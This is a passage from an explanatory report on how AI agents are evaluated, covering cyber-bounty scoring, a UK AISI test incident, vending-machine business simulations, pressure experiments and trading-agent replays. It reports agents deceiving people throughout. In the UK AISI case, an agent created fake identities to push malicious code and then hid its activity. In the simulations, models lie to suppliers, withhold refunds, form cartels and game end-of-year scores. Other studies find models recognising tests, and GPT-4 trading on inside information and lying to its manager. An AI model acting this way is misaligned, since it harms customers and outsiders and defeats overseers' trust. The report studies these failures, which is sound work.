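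Repeated attempts also cost money. The search of recent contracts used one attempt per contract. Eight attempts per contract would have cost GPT-5's operator nearly $28,000, so if they had found only the same two flaws, the $218 profit would have become a loss of about $24,000.

Xiao and colleagues found that the best models gained less from extra attempts than those of a year earlier, which suggests that newer models are more likely to succeed the first time. Counting only first attempts can still change a ranking, though. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results on 100 private test systems. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved the most systems, with 22, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had solved 21. But DeepSeek had solved the most on the first attempt, with 17. These differences are small enough to be chance, but someone who could make only one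 attempt per system would have had reason to prefer DeepSeek.

A count of successes also leaves out how the agent succeeded. In ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a system and retrieve a secret code. Mythos Preview retrieved the code in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. The test's designers wanted to know whether the agent could exploit the flaw they gave it, so they had a second AI model check which flaw it used. A payout score without that check would have been 44% higher. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, though, and finding an easier one may take skill.

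### Who pays for false reports

Bounty programmes, competitions and research benchmarks treat mistakes very differently. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other firms, ranks researchers by reputation points. Under the scale it used in 2025, researchers earned 7 points for a valid report, with more for a large bounty. They lost 5 points for a report that the receiving company closed as "not applicable" and 10 for spam. They lost none for an "informative" report, which contained something useful but required no action.

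If a company would close a wrong report as not applicable, submitting an uncertain report raises an agent's expected score only when the report has at least a 42% chance of being valid, since 7 × 0.42 roughly equals 5 × 0.58. If the company would close a wrong report as informative, submitting raises the expected score at any chance above zero.

In June 2025, the startup XBOW announced that its AI system had reached first place on HackerOne's American leaderboard. The system had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Companies had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 reports as valid. They had marked 208 as duplicates, 209 as informative and 36 as not applicable. XBOW lost no points for the 209 informative reports, but if each took half an hour to read, reading them took about 100 hours of other people's time.

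XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. The ranking therefore reflects the work of an AI system and human reviewers, and doesn't show how many bad reports the system would have submitted without them. XBOW deserves credit for disclosing the rejected reports, which the leaderboard alone doesn't show.

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, made accuracy part of the score. In the 2025 final, AI systems searched open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. A proven flaw earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6, with less for late answers. The organisers multiplied each score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of submissions that were correct. The winning team received $4 million.

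This penalty is mild, since a team with half its submissions wrong keeps 94% of its points. Suppose a team has ten correct reports of equal value and adds ten guesses, each with a 20% chance of being right. On average it then has 12 correct reports out of 20, and the multiplier falls to about 0.97, so its score rises from 10 to about 11.7. Extra guesses stop being worthwhile only when their chance of being right falls to about 5%. Software checked the reports, so false ones wasted little human time, but the same formula would still encourage a lot of guessing if people had to read them.

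OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a research benchmark for smart contracts, in February 2026. In its detection test, an agent earns credit for each flaw it reports that human auditors had already found, along with the value of the auditors' reward. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not reliably tell whether an agent's additional reports were real discoveries or false alarms, so an agent can report every suspicion without lowering its score.

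| | HackerOne leaderboard | AI Cyber Challenge | EVMbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | Costs 0 to 10 points | Lowers the multiplier | Free |
| Broken patch | Patches don't count | Earns nothing and lowers the multiplier | Earns nothing |
| Wasted reviewer time | No separate penalty | Software does the checking | Software does the checking |
| Action outside the permitted scope | Can cost points or access | No outside target available | No outside target available |

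Testing patches matters because an agent that is good at attacking may be bad at repairs. In *CyberChainBench*, the best score was 43.7% for attacks but 23.4% for patches. An owner who chose an agent because it stole $57.4 million in simulation might find that it repairs contracts poorly.

People who receive invalid reports have complained about them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the year's security reports were "AI slop". Only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four members of a small security team between half an hour and a few hours each. At the low end, that is about 30 person-hours for every real vulnerability. The project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 to try to remove the incentive to send poor reports.

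In September 2025, Stenberg praised a researcher who had used several AI tools to find problems in curl, which led to about 50 fixes. A skilled person had selected and checked these findings. A sender who checks nothing could still outrank a careful one on total bounties by submitting enough reports to get a few more right.

### Conduct that a task score would miss

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that some of its test agents had acted against real people. The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with no money or prizes at stake. A score based only on whether they retrieved the data would not have recorded what they did to outsiders.

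UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the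 conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

If the attack had worked and led the agent to the data, a scorer that checked only the data would have recorded a success. If it had failed without anyone noticing, the scorer would have recorded an ordinary failure. UK AISI learned of it because its security team noticed unusual network traffic, and the institute admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. (It has since added some and tightened its controls on internet access, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).)

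The design of the test partly explains this behavior. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters for cyberattacks, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

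One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. This is a problem for measuring consistency through repeated runs, because the formulas for best-of-eight and all-of-eight are valid only if one attempt doesn't affect the next.

UK AISI later replayed the incident in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers edited the agent's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. After the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of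 25 samples. Asking an agent whether an action is acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

They also tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges to see whether the agents would attack outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
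| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

These rates don't estimate how often the models would attack someone in ordinary use, because the researchers had switched off the safety filters and began each run with a summary of failed attempts to solve the challenge. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so it may have behaved differently than it would on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models often raised the possibility that their conduct was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

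Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but apparently for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly described practical obstacles, so that model might attack more often where an attack is easier.

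## Simulated businesses scored on their bank balance

UK AISI learned what its agents had done because someone noticed odd network traffic. Misconduct is easier to find in a simulated business, because the organiser has every email, payment and note the agent produces. In Vending-Bench 2, the best-known example, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance.

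### How the test works

An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco that costs $2 a day to operate. The fee comes to $730 over the year, which is more than the agent's starting money, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates by email and orders stock. It then moves the delivered goods from a storage space into the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week.

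Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to replace an offer with a worse one. Honest suppliers bargain hard and can go out of business. Unhappy customers may demand a refund at any time. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In its published instructions, Andon Labs tells the agent to "maximize profits and your bank account balance" and says it will be "judged solely" on the money in its account after a year. Unsold stock does not count. People discussing the benchmark often quote a blunter instruction, to do "whatever it takes" to maximise the balance, which would give an agent more freedom.

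The first version of the test focused mainly on consistency. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that even models that usually made money had runs in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. Today's leaderboard ranks models by an average, which can hide such runs. If four runs end with $10,000 and a fifth with $100, the average is $8,020. The leaderboard also offers a geometric mean, which multiplies the five balances and takes the fifth root. The result is $3,981, which much better reflects how an owner with one machine might weigh a one-in-five chance of ruin.

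In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate but are scored separately. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a round from July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents emailed each other under human names. They knew their rivals were AI models but not which model was behind which name. They could also write to "management", which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never acted.

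Drinks cost each agent $1.50, and Sol suggested that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. After Opus matched that price, Sol complained to management and asked it to punish Opus.

### What successive models did

Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in early 2026 with an average balance of $8,017.59, compared with Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478.16. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it did so partly by telling a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't. In its review of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and estimated the savings at hundreds of dollars. Claude World reports that it also got a 40% price cut after telling a supplier that it bought only from them, while it was ordering from their competitors.

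In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a cartel. Inc. quotes an email from the model proposing prices of $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Futurism reports that the model also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and no longer showed the other deceptive behaviour. Some of that behaviour returned in Claude Fable 5, released soon afterwards. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 10% of the time. Fable 5 had more chances to collude because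 it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but Andon Labs found that the share of its emails about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and paid customers $8.54 in refunds across the six games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts aren't adjusted for how many truces each model made, and an agent that makes more agreements has more to break. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and kept quiet about it for a week, and that it offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

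Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that these three newer models did not collude, but all of them lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. However, while paying $1.35 for a soda, it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

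Models often recall prices incorrectly, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This standard is sensible, but no one could apply it using only the final balance.

### Who won the July round

GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in the three-model Arena round, but Vending Times and several other outlets reported that Opus 5 won it with $11,182. That figure is Opus 5's average from the single-agent test, where it had no rivals to collude with or betray.

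The mistake matters because it makes Opus 5, the agent that broke the most promises, look like the winner of the contest in which it broke them. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while Sol broke two. Even in the single-agent test, Opus 5's lead over Sol's $9,619 could easily be due to chance, since each agent had only five runs.

### Whether misconduct paid

The table shows average balances in the single-agent test for eight models whose dealings with suppliers Andon Labs has described.

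| Model | Average balance | Lied to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | No |

The two honest models came first and last, so an agent doesn't need to lie to do well. The Arena results don't suggest that misconduct wins either. Fable 5 was the only agent to initiate collusion in its five games, and it still finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5, which refunded every customer who asked, also beat Opus 4.7, which ignored hundreds of refund requests.

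Lying may still have helped some agents get lower prices. Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount after claiming loyalty, and Opus 5.5 got a 26% lower price for soda after inventing a quote. Opus 4.7, which also made up quotes, negotiated prices about half as high as those the more honest Opus 4.8 accepted. An agent that lied and earned little may have been bad at running the business, and might have earned even less by telling the truth.

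But Opus 4.8 had many other problems. It sent fraudulent wholesalers roughly thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It left its machine mostly empty and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", possibly because it filled its working memory less often. Honesty may have lowered Opus 4.8's profit, but that effect would be hard to separate from the effects of these other problems.

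Opus 4.6 beat the previous record by about $2,500. By its own estimate, it saved hundreds of dollars by not paying refunds, so the unpaid refunds explain only part of its lead.

A controlled comparison would use one model and change only its opportunity to misbehave. Software could check each outgoing email against the agent's purchase records and block false claims about prices, or pay valid refunds automatically. The organiser would run the model with and without these controls, using the same seeds, and compare the balances. Another version would leave the agent alone and make the suppliers ignore any claims about competitors' prices. If profits fell, those claims had been raising them, although some of the claims might be true. Telling the agent to be honest is easier, but it might also make the agent more timid in general.

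Five runs are far too few to detect a $1,000 difference between two versions. If the ±$2,094 beside Opus 5's average is the standard deviation between runs, an organiser would need about 70 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If it is the standard error of the average, they would need five times as many. A run with Opus 5.5 costs $476, so 70 runs of each version would cost about $67,000. Starting with GPT-6 Sol would be cheaper, at $104 per run. Using the same seeds for both versions should reduce the number of runs needed.

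Even a well-run experiment would measure only what misconduct earns in Andon Labs' simulation, where management never steps in. In America, price-fixing is a crime, and a company can be fined up to $100 million for it. A cartel therefore resembles the 83-cent strategy in the theory of contests, with small, steady gains and a rare disaster. If the simulation has no prosecutor, the cartel is never fined and the bank balance includes only its gains.

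### Whether obeying a bad objective is gaming

Whether these agents were gaming the specification depends on what one takes the purpose of their task to be.

The agents arguably weren't gaming the test. Andon Labs told them that only the balance counted, gave them rivals to email and filled the market with dishonest suppliers. The agents made money by buying and selling drinks, as instructed, without breaking into the bank's records or exploiting a bug. A cartel that raises prices also does make the owner richer until somebody is caught. Some people compare the test to Diplomacy, a board game whose players expect to be deceived, and see nothing wrong with a model that plays to win.

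On the other hand, no reasonable owner who says "maximise profits" means "and defraud my customers". People leave such limits out of instructions because they assume everyone knows them. Andon Labs also tells the agent in the prompt that it will be evaluated on how effectively it manages the machine, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring every complaint. Diplomacy players have all agreed to be lied to, but the vending prompt contains no such agreement. Many people would feel uneasy about lying to suppliers even in an exercise they knew was fake.

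The dispute is easier to handle if we consider each act separately. If an agent stops restocking near the end of the year because unsold goods don't count, its balance goes up, but the owner is left with an empty machine. This is plainly gaming, although it is legal. Withholding a refund is similar, because the business still owes the money but the score doesn't include the debt. Price-fixing brings in real revenue, so it is better described as breaking a rule that the owner would take for granted.

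For someone deciding whether to trust an agent, the label matters less than what the agent does once the rule is explicit. Subtracting unpaid refunds and the value lost by emptying the machine from the score should stop an agent that was only following the incentives. An agent that keeps cheating after being told not to has a more serious problem. Fable 5's behavior suggests that knowing the rule isn't always enough. It described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

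### The objection that it was only a simulation

Fable 5 also treated the business as a simulation, reasoning that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". If no real person is harmed, its lies may be no worse than bluffing in poker.

*AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Andon Labs' co-founder replied that the comparison with a person playing a video game is doubtful, because it is less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from the real world. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the same agents would cheat real customers. TechFeed notes that Anthropic's own tests, which use a different method, had found Opus 5 less deceptive than the company's other recent models.

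The objection also weakens the evidence of good behaviour. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude on the grounds that this was "probably against the rules", and considered what punishments the simulation might contain. An agent that behaves well to avoid punishment may behave differently when it no longer expects to be monitored.

Suspecting a test can also reduce an agent's profit. Claude Fable 5.2 considered whether it was being tested throughout its simulated year and came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It recalled details from the benchmark's paper, such as how the simulation sets demand for each product. It suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its low rank may therefore be a poor guide to how it would run an actual shop.

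Experiments with real money avoid part of this problem. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours, Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers from a public forum and spammed them. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and the seven businesses earned nothing.

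So agents told only to make money can mistreat real people, even when they make no money. However, the experiment used different models and tasks from the vending tests, and an agent with a real bank account may still not believe its surroundings are real.

In Andon Labs' real-money contest, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. Andon Labs required the models to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and barred them from contacting strangers to find customers, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). All 15 businesses lost money.

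| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra won by spending the least, much as Grok 4.1 Fast came out ahead on Polymarket by making no trades. An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten everyone. Claude sold the most and finished second. After only three days, a business that spends money to find customers will often have a lower balance than one that doesn't, so the ranking is little help in choosing a model to run a business.

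### Experiments on pressure to hit a target

The agent in the vending tests is always told to maximise its balance, so the tests can't show how much of the misconduct comes from that instruction. Some other experiments vary the pressure on agents.

The best-known early example is from Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deception by AI. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. The agent's manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a much better quarter. The agent looked for promising low-risk trades but found none, and a colleague predicted a downturn. Then a trader passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. The agent knew that management disapproved of insider trading.

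GPT-4 traded on the tip in about three-quarters of runs. When it did, it usually hid the real reason from its manager, and it mostly repeated the lie when the manager asked directly. It made the trade less often when the researchers removed sources of pressure or told it not to trade on inside information, but the instruction didn't reduce the rate to zero. A profit table would have shown any profit from the trade, but not the use of inside information or the lying.

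GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the experiment used one carefully built story, so the 75% is mainly of historical interest, but the method has lasted better. In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2024) asked models to play the head of a financial firm that could secretly use customers' money to pay its debts. They changed one condition at a time, such as the expected profit, the firm's attitude to risk or the strictness of regulation. The models differed greatly in how often they misused the money, but they generally responded to the changes as an economist would predict. This suggests that an agent's honesty can depend on the stakes, so results from a test at one level of pressure may not hold at another.

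A later benchmark covers many more kinds of work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), by Li, Fung and colleagues, contains 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a performance target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario has one version in which the agent is ordered to achieve the result and another in which its performance is only tied to the target. Comparing the two helps to separate obedience from misconduct the agent comes up with itself.

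Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 71.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, with nine between 30% and 50%. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Both versions include a target, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the same agents would break the rules without one. Apollo's experiment is narrower but addresses this question better, because it removed the pressure.

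Li, Fung and colleagues also asked the models, separately, to judge what they had done. Many recognised that their actions were unethical, much as Fable 5 had recognised that its price-fixing was, and Mythos 5 that its attack on the software maintainer was.

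## Repeated runs and decision audits of trading agents

A replay, or backtest, feeds an agent old market data one day at a time, as if it were live. Researchers can then rerun the same days with another seed, prompt or model. But Wang points out that in a live contest, a model released next year can never trade the days covered by today's leaderboards.

Running an agent repeatedly on the same historical market data shows how much its results vary under those conditions, but not how it would do in a different market. For example, a hundred runs on data from 2022 still test the agent only on that year's market.

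### How a replay can leak the future

Companies often publish their results after the market closes. If a researcher matches news to prices by calendar date, a headline from 4:05 p.m. is paired with that day's 4 p.m. closing price, and an agent can trade at a price from before the news. Wang used data from 2026 to test a simple rule of buying a stock for one day after a headline reports better results than expected or a raised forecast, and betting against it after the opposite. With news matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang released each headline at its real publication time and traded at the next morning's opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. The 178 headlines published after the close accounted for all the apparent profit.

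A language model may also remember the test period from its training data. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how particular stocks had moved over 20-day stretches of 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't reliably stop it from using what it knows about them. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment from *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk, despite such an instruction. They also cite *Profit Mirage*, which found that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51% to 62% when the agents were tested on periods after their models' training data ended.

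Wang dealt with memory by running each period both with real names and "blind". A blind run replaces company names with codes, dates with day numbers, and prices with an index that starts at 100. Blinding is imperfect because models can sometimes work out a hidden company name from small clues. But memory seems to have mattered little in this benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better with the real names visible, and agents that saw them mostly held more stock.

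Wang also tested whether information from the future had reached the agents. The software fed each model's recorded replies through copies of the market in which everything after a chosen day was random. If this changed anything the agent saw up to that day, the replay had a leak. Wang planted 48 leaks to test the check. It caught only 36 when the chosen days fell at fixed points in the period, because most of the planted leaks lasted less than a day and the agents decided only once every five trading days. It caught all 48 when Wang chose days when the agents made decisions.

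### The same model on the same days

Wang's main study covers 91 runs of six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The models were small and mid-size, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones. Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of 56 large American stocks, but could not borrow. The agents traded in the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020.

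Runs of the same model with different seeds differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points, which is large compared with the differences between models. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart. The worst was Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model that barely traded. Without it, the gap shrinks to 5.7 points.

In Wang's blind runs, the seed fixes only the codes that stand in for company names, and the models still generate their answers partly at random. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by 5.4 points on average, though Wang also made small changes to the code between these runs. Changing the seed had about the same effect, so the seed isn't the main source of this variation. With the same seed, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 1.5% in 2026 in one run and 16.1% in another. The American market, measured by a fund that tracks the S&P 500, gained 12.1%.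 A contest with one run per model could therefore have shown Luna either well behind the market or ahead of it.

If returns are normally distributed across runs, an average difference of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If six identical models each ran once, the best would then finish almost 12 points ahead of the worst on average. A researcher would need more than 40 runs of each model to show, with a t-statistic of 2, that one earns 2 points more than another on average.

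### Separating skill from exposure

Even a consistent profit may come from holding a rising market. Wang used a factor regression to separate exposure from alpha. This finds the combination of a few broad market movements that best explains an agent's daily returns:

return − safe rate = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

The market factor is the index fund's return above the safe rate. The size factor is the return of small companies minus the index's return, and the growth factor is the return of the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 minus that of the index. The momentum factor is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Each b measures how strongly the agent's account moved with its factor. Anyone could have earned the factor returns by buying suitable funds, so only α could reflect skill at picking stocks or timing trades.

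None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, but a single run had little chance of producing a significant alpha. With a year of daily returns, the standard error of alpha is typically 7.2% a year, so only an alpha of about 14% or more would be significant. An agent with a true alpha of 5% a year, which would be excellent for a professional fund manager, would have only about a 10% chance of reaching significance. Luna's run that gained 16.1% had an estimated alpha of 11.1% a year, while the run with the same seed that gained 1.5% had an estimated alpha of −4.0%.

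The average over all runs is stronger evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents as a group showed no sign of skill. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because Wang's interval treats each combination of model and period as independent evidence, even though models that trade the same stocks in the same year are exposed to some of the same chance price movements.

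Wang also measured how much of each return came from factor exposure by adding the absolute values of the factor parts and alpha, then taking the factors' share of the total. In the median run, that share was 78%. Wang notes that KTD-Fin, a benchmark that uses Chinese stocks, also found that market and style exposure explained most of what such agents earned.

In 2022, the agents had only 44% of their money in stocks on average, so they had less to lose. All six models lost less than the market on average, which could easily pass for skill in a contest held that year. The same caution hurt them in 2020. They had 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked in February, 14% when it hit bottom in March, and still only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

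### Comparing agents with random stock picks

A year's return is one result, but an agent may make more than a hundred trades in a year. Wang scored each of the 9,101 trades by how the stock did against the index over the next five trading days. Wang then compared each trade with 1,000 random versions that kept its day and direction but replaced the stock with a random one from the same sector. The agents beat 54% of these random versions, while an agent with no skill should beat half on average.

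Seven of the 91 runs beat more than 95% of their random versions, and six did worse than 95% of theirs. If the agents had no skill, about four or five runs would fall in each group. The agents' choices of what to sell were slightly worse than chance, since the stocks they sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days.

This comparison also removes a form of survivorship bias. Wang's 56 stocks are today's largest companies, which are large partly because they did well in the past. Buying equal amounts of all 56 at the start of 2020 would have returned 40.1% that year, while the index gained 17.2%. An agent restricted to these stocks could therefore beat the index without skill, but the random picks come from the same list and have the same advantage.

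Replays can also show whether an agent's stated reason for a trade made any difference. In Wang's blind runs of Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, news was the stated reason for 29% of decisions. Wang ran these models again without headlines, and once more with each company's headlines swapped for another company's. Neither change measurably reduced returns. When there was bad news about a stock they held, the agents sold it 31.4% of the time if they could see the news and 31.2% of the time if Wang hid it, presumably because the price data had already led them to sell. An owner who read "sold on bad news" in the log would have seen a plausible reason that often had little to do with the sale.

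### Following a rule without having skill

A smaller experiment tested Wang's rule of holding 30% cash in uncertain or risk-averse markets. GPT-5.6 Luna traded nine stocks and index funds with and without the rule, using two seeds in each of the three periods. With the rule, the share of the account in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 points, and the largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 points.

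This is more caution than the rule required. An account that can't borrow has at most 100% in stocks, so keeping 30% in cash means cutting stocks by at most 30 percentage points, and only on days when the rule applies. The agent responded strongly and consistently, but an average doesn't show whether the agent ever broke the rule. It also had no particular reason to do so, unlike the agents in the experiments that linked performance targets to misconduct.

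The rule didn't measurably change the agent's returns or improve its choice of stocks. A simpler instruction to hold 30% in cash at all times raised returns by 11.9 points in the falling market of 2022 and lowered them by 21.4 points in 2020. The agent could follow an owner's instruction to take less risk, but the owner still had to decide when doing so was wise.

The prompt experiments also show that a small test can mislead. In a pilot with three models and one seed each, a set of four risk rules raised returns by 7.3 points on average. When Wang repeated the test on Luna alone, with two seeds, the same rules lowered returns by 7.5 points. Neither result was distinguishable from zero.

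In another test, three models could borrow to hold positions worth up to twice their money, but none did. This makes it more likely that Nof1's prompt caused some of the risk-taking in Alpha Arena, though the models and markets were different.

### A more favourable result

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *STOCKBENCH*, had 13 models trade 20 large American stocks over the four months from March to June 2025. They ran each model three times and averaged the results. Buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them would have returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models did better, with returns of up to 2.5%, and all 13 had smaller drawdowns than this simple strategy. (The paper's abstract is gloomier than its results, since it describes most models as struggling to beat the strategy.)

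| | Wang | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Periods | 2020, 2022 and most of 2026 | Four months of 2025 |
| Baseline | S&P 500 fund: +17.2%, −18.6%, +12.1% | Equal amounts of 20 stocks: +0.4% |
| Trading costs | Included | Not included |
| Test for skill | Factor regression and random stocks | Return and risk compared with the baseline |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A cautious agent is more likely to beat a flat market than one that rises 12%, and Wang's agents also beat the market when it fell. Trading costs would have reduced the lead in StockBench. An agent that traded a tenth of its account each day, at a cost of 0.05% of the amount traded, would have lost about 0.4 percentage points over the 82 trading days.

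Holding cash could explain the smaller drawdowns, but it can't easily explain returns of more than 2% when the average stock barely rose. These agents must have held better stocks than the baseline or traded at better times. Chen and colleagues didn't run a factor regression or compare the agents with random picks, so their results can't show whether the agents were skilled or just favoured stocks that happened to do well.

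The returns of the best-performing model, Qwen3-235B-Think, had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points across its three runs, so its lead of 2.1 points was consistent. But all three runs covered the same four months, so they cannot show whether the model would do as well in other periods. A model that always favours technology stocks, for instance, would do well in every run if those stocks rose during those months.

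Further tests by Chen and colleagues suggest that results depended heavily on the market and the list of stocks. Every agent did worse than the baseline in a falling market from January to April 2025 and better than it in a rising market from May to August. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B moved from last place to first. Agents would lag in a falling market and lead in a rising one if they held riskier stocks than the baseline, although the smaller drawdowns in the main test don't fully fit that explanation. Kimi K2 lost 4.6% when it could choose from five stocks and gained 3.2% with ten, a larger difference than the gap between the best and worst models in the main test.

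Chen and colleagues also conclude that news helped the agents. Removing it lowered Kimi K2's return from 1.9% to 1.4%, but the drop is well within the normal variation between its runs, and GPT-OSS-120B's return didn't change. These results are consistent with Wang's finding that the agents earned about as much without headlines.

### Auditing individual decisions

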